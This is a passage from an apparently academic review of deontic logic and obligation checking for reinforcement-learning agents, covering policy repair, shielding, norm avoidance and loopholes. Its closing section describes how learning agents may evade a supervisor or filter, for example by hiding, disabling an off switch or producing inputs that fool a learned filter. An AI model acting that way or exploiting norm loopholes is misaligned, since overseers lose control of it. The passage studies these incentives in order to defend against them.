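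An agent in EAU never faces a normative dilemma, where its obligations conflict, because it always has at least one optimal action, and that action can't guarantee both A and its opposite. When Pac-Man is trapped between two scared ghosts, he ought to do whatever has the highest expected value, even if that means eating one.

### From an MDP to a stit model

The park robot example shows how to turn an MDP into a stit model. The root of the tree is the robot's starting state, Loaded. If the robot crosses the lawn, the next moment is "Empty at step 1". If it takes the path, the next moment is either "Loaded at step 1" or "Empty at step 1", each with probability one half. Every later visit to a state adds a new moment, so the two-state MDP unrolls into an infinite tree. The action "lawn" at the root is the set of histories that begin with the robot crossing the lawn. Each moment keeps the labels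 of its state, and the value of a history is the discounted sum of its rewards.

With these values, the formula for Q becomes:

Q(K) = Σ Pr(m′ | m) · (R(m′) + γ · max Q(K′))

This is the Bellman equation for the optimal Q-values of an MDP in which the agent receives its reward on entering a state. The stit model and the MDP therefore have the same optimal actions. Q(lawn) is 8 and Q(path) is 6, as before.

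The 2022 definition multiplies the value of each history by its probability, but a single infinite history usually has a probability of zero. Makarova and Abbas (2025) correct this in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* by assigning probabilities to sets of histories that share the same beginning.

### Obligations of a whole strategy

The 2022 definition depends only on what the agent's first action guarantees. Suppose K₂ in the worked example led to values of 9 and 4 instead of 10 and 5. Its expected value would be 6.5, so K₁ would be optimal. The agent could still choose badly at the second moment, so the histories in K₁ include those of both K₃ and K₄, and K₁ alone doesn't guarantee the outcome of K₃. But an agent that continues to act optimally is certain to take K₃.

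In 2024, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas accordingly defined strategic obligations. A strategy assigns an action to every moment, just as a policy assigns one to every state. The agent has a strategic obligation to see to it that A if its optimal strategy guarantees A. A program can check this as follows:

1. Compute the optimal policy.
2. Delete every action that this policy does not take. Only chance now determines what happens.
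3. Use the model checker Storm to test whether the PCTL formula is true in the starting state.
4. If it is, the agent has the obligation.

For the park robot, the first step returns "always cross the lawn". With the path deleted, the robot is certain to reach the grass, so the formula Pr≤0.05[◇grass] is false and the robot has no obligation to keep off the grass.

The optimal policy determines which obligations the agent has, but a trained agent may follow a worse policy and violate them. To check for this, an engineer keeps the trained policy's actions in step 2 instead of the optimal policy's, and can then change the trained policy if it violates an obligation.

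Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tested the method on cartpole, a standard task in which a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright. Their finite model had 50,000 states, and each obligation took about 21 to 25 seconds to check, so a designer could test more than a hundred in an hour. Because cartpole has continuous positions and speeds, the results apply to the real task only as far as the model represents it accurately.

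They also used the windy-drone MDP to check a contrary-to-duty obligation for the drone that must avoid the playground on its way to the hospital. Wind can blow the drone into the playground even if it follows the best policy, so the designer needs to know what the drone ought to do there. Such a check can start from a state inside the playground instead of the launch site.

Whether the drone has a duty to leave depends on its rewards. Suppose the playground is a strip one cell wide, and at each step the wind has a 10 per cent chance of blowing the drone in each of the three wrong directions. If the optimal policy heads straight out, the drone has an 80 per cent chance of leaving at each step, or 96 per cent within two steps. If the quickest way to the hospital is along the strip, the optimal policy may follow it. The drone then leaves only when the wind blows it sideways, which has a 20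 per cent chance of happening at each step, or 36 per cent within two. A duty to leave within two steps with a probability of at least 90 per cent passes the check in the first case and fails in the second.

The drone has the same duties inside the playground whether the wind blew it there or it entered on purpose, because the MDP's state doesn't record how it arrived. To derive a duty to pay a fine or apologise, the designer would have to add past violations to the state and reward the drone for paying or apologising.

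### Too many obligations

A designer can check only the obligations she thinks of, and the speeding nurse robot shows why that isn't enough. Listing every possible obligation is impractical because there can be more than 100,000 even among short formulas, and most are trivial. In one grid world, for example, a randomly generated obligation concerned the probability of staying inside a wall until falling off a cliff. The agent can't violate this obligation because it can't enter the wall.

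Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore built a program that learns which obligations a person finds interesting. Four graduate students each rated ten random obligations from 0 to 100. The program then proposed 20 more, one at a time, and used each rating to choose the next. A final test mixed ten new random obligations with ten chosen by the program. The program's choices averaged 66, and the random ones averaged 13.

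This shows that the program can learn what a person likes to read, at least for four people who already knew formal logic. It is weaker evidence that the program would find a dangerous obligation. The program sometimes focused on a proposition the student had rated highly and missed others that might have been just as interesting, which is a drawback in a tool meant to find surprises.

### When the reward is wrong

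The park robot's optimal policy always crosses the lawn, so the robot has no duty to keep off the grass and even has a duty to cross it. A badly trained robot that keeps to the path violates its obligations, and more training would be the remedy.

This is a serious objection if EAU is supposed to determine what an agent morally ought to do. A utility function that leaves out somebody's interests produces duties that ignore them, and the logic has no other standard for criticising those duties. *Agency and Deontic Logic*, a review of Horty's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, makes the related complaint that the emphasis on utilitarianism is perhaps the book's main limitation.

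Shea-Blymyer and Abbas can reply that they don't present EAU as a moral theory. They point out that "utilitarianism" in its name refers only to the way it evaluates histories. EAU works well for finding faults in a reward and stating them in terms a designer can understand. If she learns that her robot ought to cross the lawn under the current reward, she can correct the reward. But she must already know that the robot should keep off the grass, and that norm has to come from a source other than the reward.

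If an agent has only one optimal policy, everything permitted is also obligatory. Once the other actions are removed, every PCTL formula is either true or false in the starting state, and the agent ought to make it true if it is true and false if it is false. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas wanted an ambulance that may leave the highway early but doesn't have to, which requires at least two optimal policies.

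Ties of this kind are fragile, since the park robot is free to choose between the lawn and the path only if the penalty for crossing is exactly 2.4 points. A designer could count policies as optimal if their value is within some margin of the best, much as Schiehl's tolerance treats nearly equal actions as equal. The robot's freedom would then depend on the size of the margin, and a policy that breaks a rule might fall within it because it does so only rarely.

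Horty's dominance ordering permits more actions because it often can't rank the options. In the merging example, the car may merge or wait. But it has that choice only because the ordering ignores probabilities, and the choice disappears once somebody estimates how often drivers brake.

### The circularity problem

Makarova and Abbas state an agent's duties separately, in EAU, instead of deriving them from the reward for its task. Their example is a home care robot that reminds an elderly person to take medication, helps her shower and makes breakfast. The robot's reward favours finishing all three quickly. But people expect breakfast to follow the shower and medication to follow breakfast, except on fasting days, and the robot should let the person linger over her coffee. It is hard to design a reward that balances all these norms.

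In EAU, however, an obligation is whatever optimal actions guarantee, and optimality requires a utility. If the task reward R doesn't supply that utility, a second, "deontic" reward, R_d, must, though nobody has written it down. Meeting the obligations then means acting optimally according to R_d. Among the policies that are best for R_d, the robot should choose the one that is best for R, which is a lexicographic order with the norms first.

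Makarova and Abbas doubt that a designer can always choose rewards that make the best policy satisfy a given requirement. For some requirements in linear temporal logic, no reward that depends only on the current state can do this, and they suspect that the same is true of PCTL. The designer would then have to assign values to whole histories instead of adding them up from single steps. This is possible in principle, and the highway program could already value a history by the shortest time to collision that occurs in it. But the designer still needs a criterion for deciding which histories get high values, and the natural way to state it is a logical formula that describes acceptable behaviour.

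The definition is now circular. An agent ought to do what is true in the best histories, which are those with the highest utility, and they have the highest utility because they satisfy the formula that describes what the agent ought to do. Makarova and Abbas acknowledge that this seems to make a deontic utility unnecessary, which conflicts with the basic premise of Horty's approach, that obligations come from utilities.

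The circle arises when a designer starts with the norms and uses EAU to impose them. It does not affect the 2022 and 2024 checks, which take the utility from the task reward and work out what follows from it. A simpler logic might be enough for imposing norms. *Session 10*, a set of Ruhr University Bochum course notes on stit logic, describes a version that marks some histories as ideal without giving any of them a value. Makarova and Abbas's method for finding a compliant policy also works without R_d. The designer supplies a PCTL formula, and neither their algorithm nor the proof of their main theorem uses the stit part of the logic.

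## Changing a policy until it meets an obligation

If a check finds that the park robot is almost certain to reach the grass, the designer has to change something. Correcting the reward is hard when it already balances several requirements. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas leave the reward as it is and change the policy instead, and Makarova and Abbas do the same with a different algorithm. Both try to solve this problem:

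maximise V(s₀), over all policies under which the starting state s₀ satisfies a given PCTL formula

Here V(s₀) is the discounted return from the agent's mission. *Approximate Dynamic Programming with Probabilistic Temporal Logic Constraints* (2018) had already posed a problem of this kind without deontic logic.

### Why the best policy is hard to find

Without a constraint, an MDP always has an optimal policy that takes one fixed action in each state. With a constraint, the best policy may need both chance and memory. Suppose the park robot must satisfy Pr≤0.05[◇grass]. If its policy depends only on the current state and gives the lawn any probability at all, the robot will almost surely cross the lawn sooner or later. The only compliant policy of this kind is to take the path every time, which has a value of 4.8. But the robot could draw lots before its first trip, then cross the lawn every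 time with a probability of 5 per cent and never cross it otherwise. This policy satisfies the formula and has a higher value:

0.05 · 8 + 0.95 · 4.8 = 4.96

The robot has to remember the result of the draw. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, say the difficulty arises because the return discounts the future and the formula does not.

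Sometimes there is no best policy at all. Savas, Verginis and colleagues (2021), in *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints*, describe an agent that must reach a target with probability 1. At each step, it can stay where it is for free or pay 1 to go to the target. If it goes with probability δ at each step, its expected cost is:

δ / (1 − γ(1 − δ))

With γ = 0.9, the loss is about 0.092 when δ is 0.01 and about 0.01 when δ is 0.001. A smaller positive δ always gives a smaller loss, but with δ = 0 the agent never arrives.

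Designers often prefer deterministic policies without memory because they are simple to run. According to Ohlmann, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2025) in *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems*, deciding whether such a policy can satisfy a PCTL formula is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Allowing randomness can make a problem easier. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) points out that when the constraint limits an expected cost, an algorithm can find the best randomised policy efficiently, but finding the best deterministic one is NP-hard.

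### Two gradients

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas start from a known policy and improve it in small steps. They represent the policy as a table with the probability of each action in each state. For the drone that must avoid the playground on its way to the hospital, the table has 64 entries, for 16 states with four actions each. They then compute two gradients, which show how a small change in each entry would affect a quantity:

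- The **utility gradient** shows the effect on V, the expected return from the mission.
- The **probability gradient** shows the effect on f, the probability that the drone satisfies the formula.

Both V and f are solutions of systems of linear equations, and solving further linear equations gives their gradients. This requires the transition probabilities.

Following the utility gradient alone would lead back to the policy that is best for the mission, and following the probability gradient alone would ignore the mission. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas compare three ways of combining the two goals:

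- **Line search:** The program computes the policy with the highest f and the policy with the highest V. It tries 100 mixtures between them and keeps the one with the highest V among those that meet the threshold.
- **Average gradient:** Every update follows the average of the two gradients.
- **Alternating gradient:** The update follows the probability gradient when f is below the threshold and the utility gradient otherwise.

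### Results for the drone

The drone earns 10 points at each step in the hospital and loses 1 point at each step elsewhere. It is obliged to stay out of the playground with a probability of at least 75 per cent. The detour is almost twice as long as the direct route.

| Policy | Expected utility | Probability of avoiding the playground |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the mission | about 142 | about 1% |
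| Line search | about 110 | almost 100% |
| Average gradient | just under 110 | almost 100% |
| Alternating gradient | almost 120 | about 75% |

The line search found no compliant mixture with higher utility than the safest policy. As the mixture moved away from that policy, utility fell at first and recovered only after about 40 of the 100 steps. By about step 50, the drone no longer met the threshold. A mixture chooses between the two routes afresh in every cell, so the drone probably wastes time going back and forth.

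The average gradient made the drone much safer than the obligation required, but worse at its mission. Small steps along the average of the two gradients should increase V + f, so it is odd that the sum fell from about 142 to about 111. Perhaps the steps were too large, or the program rescaled the gradients. The average also depends on the units of the reward. If the designer doubled every reward, the utility gradient would double too, and the obligation would have less influence on the average. The same difficulty arises when a designer chooses the weight of a penalty.

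The alternating gradient uses the threshold directly, so it needs no such weight, and it needs only one gradient per update. Once f reached 75 per cent, it oscillated around that level while utility rose. The last policy may therefore fall just short of the threshold, so the designer has to save one that meets it.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also varied the step size and the number of table entries that each update changed. Changing only one entry had almost no effect, and the drone still entered the playground on 99 per cent of its flights. With 16 or more entries, it avoided the playground with a probability of 75 to 82 per cent, and its utility was between 107 and 119. The settings from the main experiment gave a utility of 114 in this comparison, so "almost 120" may be a high point of the oscillation.

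### Unknown rewards and a conditional duty

In another experiment, the agent did not know the rewards in advance. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas generated 24 random grids of 12 by 12 cells, each with ten walls, ten pits, ten coins and a goal. A coin earned 5 points, the goal earned 10, and a pit deducted 10. Reaching the goal or a pit ended the run. The agent had to avoid all the coins with a probability above 75 per cent, even though they earned points. It began with a random policy and guesses about the rewards, and corrected the guesses after every run of up to 100 steps. A shield blocked forbidden actions while the agent explored, and the alternating gradient updated its policy.

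Over 500 rounds of training, the average probability of avoiding the coins rose but levelled off below 70 per cent, which did not meet the obligation. This average over 24 grids does not show how many agents complied. The updates still helped, since agents trained behind the shield with only the utility gradient complied far less without the shield.

The drone also received a conditional duty. It may fly over the playground if it first stops at a checkpoint, where somebody inspects its cargo. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas write this as:

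Pr≥0.75[◇playground] → Pr≥0.9[◇checkpoint]

A policy satisfies this formula if it makes the first part false or the second part true. The program can therefore find one policy that avoids the playground and another that visits the checkpoint, and keep the one with the higher utility. Avoiding the playground gave a utility of almost 120 and visiting the checkpoint gave less than 40, so the drone avoids the playground.

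The formula is much weaker than the duty it is meant to express. Its first part is already false if the drone enters the playground on 70 per cent of its flights, so the drone could do that without ever visiting the checkpoint. The formula also ignores the order of events, so an inspection after the flight over the playground would count. A closer translation would be:

Pr≤0.25[¬checkpoint U playground]

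This limits the probability that the drone enters the playground before any inspection to 25 per cent.

Visiting the checkpoint scored so badly because the policy had no memory. After the inspection, the drone could have taken the short route over the playground, but its policy had to choose the same action in each cell before and after the inspection. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas acknowledge that with memory, visiting the checkpoint would have been the better option. Recording in the state whether the drone has been inspected would provide enough memory.

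### Improving a policy one state at a time

Makarova and Abbas adapt policy iteration, a standard method that repeatedly replaces the action in one state with a better one. Their algorithm handles obligations of the form Pr≥λ[Φ U Ψ], meaning that the agent must reach Ψ with a probability of at least λ and keep Φ true until then. It begins with a policy that meets the obligation. It then visits the states in turn and does the following:

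1. It computes the value of the current policy.
2. It finds the states where success is certain and those where success is impossible.
3. For every other state s, it computes x(s), the probability of success under the current policy.
4. For each action a in the state it is visiting, it computes Y(s, a) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′), the probability of success after that action.
5. It allows the actions for which Y(s, a) is at least λ. If success is impossible from s, it allows every action.
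6. It finds the allowed action that gives the policy the highest value.
7. It adopts that action if the value increases.

The algorithm stops when it has visited every state without making a change.

In the first test, an agent with four states had to reach s₃ with a probability of at least 0.4. Two changes to its policy led to the best compliant policy, which Makarova and Abbas had found separately by trying every policy.

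| Change | Value at the start | Probability of reaching s₃ |
|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 69.98 | 0.44 |
| New action in s₁ | 70.39 | 0.44 |
| New action in s₂ | 71.05 | 1.00 |

Neither change reduced the probability of success, so this run doesn't show what happens when the mission and the obligation conflict.

The algorithm can get stuck when an improvement requires changes in several states at once. In a second test, a robot moved through a grid with six states and had to reach one of them with a probability of at least 0.3. The algorithm raised the value of its policy from 14.64 to 26.03 and stopped, although the best compliant policy had a value of 78.71.

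To escape such dead ends, Makarova and Abbas sometimes let the algorithm adopt a random allowed action, with probability ε, even if the value falls. In a harder task, the robot had to reach a goal while avoiding a hazard, with a probability of at least 0.85. In one run, the value first dropped from 149.71 to 149.53 and then rose to the maximum, 168.42. They ran the algorithm 100 times for each ε. It did best with ε = 0.4, finding the optimal policy in 42 runs.

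An engineer could repeat the search and keep the best compliant result. With a 42 per cent success rate, ten runs have a 99.6 per cent chance of finding the optimum at least once. But an MDP with only six states is also small enough to try every policy, and the success rate may well be lower in larger MDPs. In *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2025) propose a more general search for policies that satisfy structural constraints and still perform well if the MDP changes slightly. They tested it on a few hundred benchmarks.

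### An error in the proof

Makarova and Abbas claim to prove that, with ε = 0, the algorithm ends with a policy that meets the obligation and that no single permitted change can improve. Their argument is that every update preserves the obligation, because step 5 allows only actions with a high enough probability of success. But step 5 measures that probability from the state where the agent takes the action, while the obligation concerns the starting state. A small example shows the difference, with a threshold of 0.5:

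1. The agent starts in s₀, where its only action leads to s₁ with a probability of 0.6 and otherwise to failure.
2. In s₁, the initial policy takes a safe action that always succeeds. The probability of success from s₀ is 0.6, so the agent meets its obligation.
3. A faster action in s₁ earns more but succeeds only half the time. Its probability of success is 0.5, so step 5 allows it and the algorithm adopts it.
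4. The probability of success from s₀ is now 0.6 · 0.5 = 0.3, so the agent violates its obligation.

No later step corrects this. When the algorithm returns to s₀, the only action there has a probability of 0.3, so step 5 allows no action. Makarova and Abbas state that the current action always passes the test wherever success is possible, but here it fails, so the theorem is false as stated.

Waiting causes a similar error. Suppose an agent can earn a reward by staying where it is. Step 4 gives waiting the same probability of success as the agent's current plan, because it assumes the agent will carry out the plan afterwards. If the plan meets the threshold, step 5 allows waiting, and the algorithm may make the agent wait for ever.

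The test can also be too strict, because an obligation that holds at the start does not require every later state to meet the same threshold. In the four-state example, the initial policy met the obligation even though its action in s₂ had no chance of reaching s₃. Step 5 would have forbidden that action.

All three problems have the same simple remedy. Before adopting a change, the algorithm should recompute the probability of success from s₀ under the new policy and reject the change if the result is below λ. This requires solving one more system of linear equations for each action it considers. With this check, the rest of the proof works. The error doesn't undermine the reported experiments, because Makarova and Abbas checked separately whether the final policies satisfied the formula.

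### Dividing the risk in advance

A constraint on the whole policy makes the choices in different states depend on each other. *Resource Allocation Among Agents with MDP-Induced Preferences* (2011) makes this point about agents with limited resources. Bellman's principle of choosing the best action in each state separately no longer holds for them. In the example, how much risk the agent can take in s₁ depends on how much it has taken in s₀.

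Hamel-De le Court and colleagues keep track of this by adding a risk allowance to the state. It is an upper limit on the probability that the agent will ever reach an unsafe state from there. When the agent chooses an action, it also chooses an allowance for each state that might come next. These allowances must satisfy two conditions:

- Their average, weighted by the transition probabilities, must not exceed the current allowance.
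- None may be lower than the minimum risk from the state in question.

If failure counts as an unsafe state, the agent in the example starts with an allowance of 0.5. Failure needs an allowance of 1, so the allowance q for s₁ must satisfy:

0.4 · 1 + 0.6 · q ≤ 0.5

This gives q ≤ 1/6. The fast action fails half the time, so the agent may take it with probability at most 1/3. At 1/3, its overall probability of success is 0.6 · 5/6 = 0.5, which is the threshold. Makarova and Abbas consider only deterministic policies, so even with the corrected test their agent would always have to take the safe action.

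Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that an agent restricted in this way stays within the limit during and after training, and that the restriction excludes no optimal policy, apart from a small approximation error. The impossibility proof by Heck and colleagues does not apply because the agent divides its allowance between the possible outcomes before it knows which will occur. In the example with two rooms, it could assign all the risk to the left room and none to the right.

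The method requires the transition probabilities that affect safety, but not the rewards. *ProSh* (2025) extends it to agents without a model, which have to estimate the risk. Its guarantee depends on how accurate the estimate is, and its theoretical results focus on deterministic environments.

Ohlmann and colleagues extend the idea to some obligations that contain other probabilistic obligations. An example is a duty to remain, with probability at least 0.9, in states from which the chance of avoiding a crash is at least 0.8. Whether a state qualifies depends on what the agent will do there. Makarova and Abbas suggest first labelling the states that satisfy the inner obligation, but the labels would have to change with the policy. Ohlmann and colleagues instead compute lower bounds on all the probabilities for a single policy.

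### After the obligation has failed

Step 5 treats bad situations inconsistently. If the threshold is 0.5 and the agent reaches a state where its best chance of success is 0.3, the algorithm allows no action, but if its best chance is zero, the algorithm allows every action. A designer would probably want the agent to do the best it can when success is still possible, and to follow some other rule when it isn't.

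The drone example shows why the second case matters. Suppose the drone ought to reach the hospital without entering the playground, but the wind blows it in. It can no longer satisfy the formula, so the algorithm picks the best action for the mission, even if that keeps the drone over the playground. A contrary-to-duty norm would add a requirement for the playground cells, such as leaving within two steps.

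The designer could impose this requirement without making the original obligation harder to meet. The drone has already violated the obligation once it is inside the playground, so its actions there cannot change the probability of a violation. But they can reduce the mission's return, which the algorithm would have to take into account when choosing a route near the playground.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas check a duty of this kind but do not change a policy to meet it. They put a high reward on the checkpoint, so that the drone ought to go there, and then force it north towards the playground. From there, the drone ought to return to the start with a probability of at least 0.6, so that it can try again. In *Deontic Challenges Combined with ASP Planning*, Schmitt (2025) gives a learning agent a planner that handles duties arising from violations, and tests it on an extended version of the game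 FrozenLake with moving obstacles. Such a planner can respond to a violation after it occurs, whereas a fixed policy must already contain the right action for every state the agent might reach.

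## Learners that avoid the norm instead of obeying it

A policy can meet an obligation by avoiding the situations in which the obligation applies. The drone met its conditional duty by staying away from the playground, so it never needed the checkpoint. This was harmless because the drone carried no biohazardous cargo over the children. In other cases, the norm fails to achieve its purpose even though the agent violates nothing.

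Suppose a robot inspects the pumps in a factory and must report every fault it finds. It loses 5 points for the time each report takes, and 100 points if it finds a fault and doesn't report it. Its usual route passes a broken pump. It loses 2 points if it takes a detour around the pump.

| Choice | Cost | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Usual route, report the fault | 5 | 0 |
| Usual route, keep silent | 100 | 1 |
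| Detour | 2 | 0 |

The optimal policy is to take the detour. The violation specification ◇(found ∧ ¬report) never becomes true, and the pump stays broken.

Raising the penalty from 100 to 10,000 does not help, because it changes only the second row, which the robot already avoids. No penalty makes this robot report the fault. If the penalty is below 2, the robot finds the fault and keeps silent, and above 2 it takes the detour.

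A larger penalty can even make the detour more attractive. If one report in a hundred gets lost and counts as silence, a robot that reports loses an average of 5 + 0.01 · 100 = 6 points when the penalty is 100, and 105 points when it is 10,000. A robot that gave the norm strict priority would take the detour no matter how long it was.

If the robot finds a fault on its usual route with probability q, its expected loss from reporting is 5q points, so the detour is better whenever q is above 0.4. The robot therefore avoids the places where faults are most common. The designer could give it 4 points per report, which would reduce the loss per report to 1 point and make the usual route better. But if the robot received more than 5 points per report, it would gain from every fault and would have a reason to damage pumps if it could.

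### Missing conditions and convenient exceptions

*Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning* (Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "norm avoidance" for cases where an agent follows the formal rules of a norm but uses loopholes to get round its purpose.

An agent can avoid a norm by keeping the norm's condition from arising, as the inspection robot does, or by bringing about an exception. Alcaraz's dissertation gives an example of bringing about an exception, in which a tram must keep to the speed limit unless it is behind schedule. The tram waits at a stop to pick up extra passengers, which makes it late, and then speeds. Similarly, some people adopted dogs during the Covid-19 lockdowns because dog owners were allowed out for walks. Pac-Man would have the same incentive if he were allowed to eat the orange ghost in self-defence whenever it was next to him. Since eating ghosts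 earns points, he would benefit from staying close to it.

The dissertation's formal definition covers only exceptions. A step is norm avoidant if an exception has defeated a norm, the agent does not do what the norm would otherwise require, and neither of these excuses applies:

1. Something other than the agent brought about the exception, and no route to the agent's goal complies with the norm.
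2. The exception arose on a fully compliant route to one of the agent's goals, and no compliant route would have left the norm in force.

Alcaraz's definition counts a step as avoidant if any one of the excuses is missing. Under that definition, a car that drove over the pavement because the road was completely blocked would be avoiding the norm. Alcaraz's own tests count this as correct behaviour, which makes sense only if one excuse is enough.

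The inspection robot falls outside this definition because no exception defeats its duty, and it never fails to comply. The boundary depends partly on wording, since "keep to the speed limit unless you are late" forbids the same behaviour as "if you are on time, keep to the speed limit". Still, in practice a monitor can detect the tram's speeding and compare it with a record of what caused the delay, while the robot's detour produces no such event.

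### Tracing who caused the exception

Alcaraz's remedies have the agent learn whether it caused an exception itself. For each norm, a function C returns −1 when the agent does not comply and 0 otherwise, and a function D returns −1 while an exception defeats the norm and 0 otherwise. A violation is non-compliance without an exception:

V = min(0, C − D)

For a tram that speeds while late, C and D are both −1, so V is 0. If it speeds while on time, V is −1.

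The agent learns a Q-function for each of these signals. Each one estimates the lowest value expected along the route, instead of the sum used in ordinary Q-functions. An exception usually lasts for many steps, so a sum would make a longer route seem to involve more of it.

The agent counts as responsible for an exception if it takes an action when another available action has a higher Q_D, which means that the other action was less likely to lead to the exception. The program remembers this for the rest of the run. A further signal, C†, records non-compliance only with norms whose exceptions the agent is responsible for. Alcaraz then proposes three priority orders:

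- **Lex** minimises violations, then C† non-compliance, and finally maximises the reward.
- **Lex-C** adds two objectives before the reward. The agent first reaches as many of its goals as possible, then prefers the route with the least non-compliance of any kind.
- **Lex-O** uses the same order as Lex-C but excuses an exception that arose while the agent was pursuing another goal by a compliant route.

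With Lex, the tram leaves on time. The only violation among its options is speeding while on time, but waiting and then speeding has a C† value of −1 because the tram caused its own delay. That leaves departing on time or not departing at all, and departing earns more reward.

Alcaraz tested the methods on six small environments, which vary in who causes the exception, whether a fully compliant route to the goal exists, and whether a second goal requires the agent to pass through the state that creates the exception. The last four columns show which methods produced the behaviour Alcaraz considers correct.

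| Situation | Exception caused by | Compliant route | Second goal | Reward only | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, road blocked | outside event | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Car, road blocked, longer way round | outside event | yes | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Household buys energy | agent | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Household shares, then buys energy | agent | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
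| Tram waits at a stop | agent | yes | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Tram waits at a busy stop | agent | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |

In the second row, the car under Lex drives over the pavement because that route is quicker. This does not count against the car because it did not block the road. Under Lex-C, the car takes the longer route because both routes reach the goal and only the longer one is fully compliant.

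In the energy examples, a household may buy from the national grid only if it has taken less than it needs from a shared pool. An agent whose only objective is the reward breaks this rule. It could also deliberately take slightly less than it needs so that it may buy cheap energy and store it until prices rise, which is norm avoidance. In another example, the agent takes less because sharing with its neighbours is itself one of its goals. Lex and Lex-C let the agent share but not buy afterwards, while Lex-O lets it do both. Alcaraz considers Lex-O's result correct, but recommends Lex-C to anyone who disagrees.

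At the busy stop, serving more passengers is also a goal, so the tram may wait. It then makes up the time by shortening its next stop instead of speeding.

These results show that the priority orders work as Alcaraz designed them to in six deterministic examples, each built to isolate one combination of factors. They are little evidence of how the orders would work in larger environments. Where outcomes depend on chance, the test of responsibility may be too strict, because a tram that helped a wheelchair user to board would be responsible for any delay that this made more likely. The excuse in Lex-O also depends on how the engineer defines the goals. If giving a neighbour any amount of energy counts as sharing, the household can qualify for the exception with a token gift. Alcaraz also points out that two agents could defeat each other's norms. If two trams held each other up, neither would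 have caused its own delay.

None of the three orders stops the inspection robot's detour by itself. Neither reporting nor the detour involves any violations or exceptions, so Lex ranks the detour higher for its greater reward. Lex-C and Lex-O do the same unless the engineer makes inspecting the pump a goal. Since goals come before the reward in both orders, the robot would then inspect the pump and report the fault.

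### The merchant that stays near home

The merchant needed a similar addition. When Neufeld and colleagues only forbade it to enter dangerous areas, it circled near its home until the episode timed out. It avoided the journey on which the ban was supposed to protect it. Because it obeyed the ban completely, this is not norm avoidance in Alcaraz's sense. The self-driving car that stays in the garage to rule out collisions has the same problem.

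The remedy was a higher-priority duty to reach the market before sunset. It works partly because the merchant cannot prevent the duty from applying. Being at home triggers it, every episode starts there, and sunset comes whatever the merchant does.

Pac-Man has more control over his duty to eat a ghost before the score reaches 100, because the deadline never arrives if the score stays low. The score often stayed below 100 under DQN with the conflicting vegan rule, though this may have been due to poor play and not because the agent had learned to avoid the norm. Even so, a designer who wants to rule out avoidance should choose triggers and deadlines that the agent cannot influence. For the inspection robot, that could mean a duty to check every pump between the start and end of its shift.

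### When avoidance is acceptable

A builder who doubts that she can finish a job by Friday is prudent not to promise it. She keeps a duty from arising, as the inspection robot does, but the robot's choice is not prudent.

The duty to keep promises protects people who rely on them. If a builder never promises to finish by Friday, nobody relies on her to do so. The duty to report faults in a pump protects people near it, and they are in just as much danger if a robot arranges not to know about a fault. This suggests that an agent may avoid a duty if doing so also removes the reason for the duty.

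By this standard, the drone may avoid the playground, since cargo that never flies over children doesn't need the inspection. A hospital robot that must help any patient who calls must not stay out of earshot, because patients it can't hear still need help. The tram must not make itself late so that it can speed, because being late doesn't make the street any safer.

The lockdown dog is a harder case. A newly adopted dog needs walks, so the reason for the exception is genuine. But each additional walker adds to the contact between people that the lockdown was meant to reduce. Alcaraz would look at why the owner got the dog. If the owner wanted one anyway, she has done nothing wrong by walking it.

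Alcaraz also argues that people have a right to adopt a dog, even if only to go outside, and that a law against doing so would probably affect genuine dog lovers too. Artificial agents have no such rights, so they should behave ideally, not just permissibly. That is a good reason to hold machines to a stricter standard, but it must still allow choices like the drone's. A robot that accepted every task, including those it could not finish, would break more duties than one that declined some.

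For the inspection robot, the designer can bring the norm closer to its purpose by penalising faults that go unreported, whether or not the robot found them. Suppose the pump is broken half the time, and somebody else later discovers a missed fault with probability d. The usual route has an expected cost of 0.5 · 5 = 2.5. The cost of the detour is now:

2 + 0.5 · d · 100 = 2 + 50d

The usual route is better as long as more than 1 per cent of missed faults are discovered. A larger penalty now also helps, since with a penalty of 1000, discovering one missed fault in a thousand would be enough. But the designer has to decide which faults the robot could reasonably have found, or the robot will lose points for faults that no inspection would have revealed.

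### Learning behind a filter

A filter prevents many violations, but an agent that learns while the filter is running may learn to bypass it. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies this with a modified-action MDP, which adds a function P_A(a | π, s) to an ordinary MDP. This function gives the probability that an agent with policy π actually performs action a in state s. For a filter that removes forbidden actions, P_A gives those actions a probability of 0 and rescales the probabilities of the others. Because P_A depends on the whole policy, it can also represent a supervisor who examines how the agent would behave in other states before letting it act.

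An agent can gain from evading its supervisor in two ways. It can move to states where the supervisor interferes less, for example by hiding or by disabling its off switch. Langlois and Everitt call the motive for this an adversarial state incentive. The agent can also change its policy so that the supervisor does not react, for example by choosing actions that narrowly escape the filter. The motive for this is an adversarial policy incentive. Langlois and Everitt mention an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled a learned filter.

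Whether an agent has these incentives depends on how it learns:

- **Q-learning** has neither. It values the next state by the best action there, even if the filter would block that action, so the agent learns as if there were no filter.
- **Virtual Sarsa** values the next state by the action that the policy proposes there. It also ignores the filter.
- **Empirical Sarsa** uses the action that the agent actually performs next. It takes future interference into account but ignores interference with the current action, so it has only the state incentive.
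- **Evolution strategies** try out whole policies and keep those that earn the most. They have both incentives.

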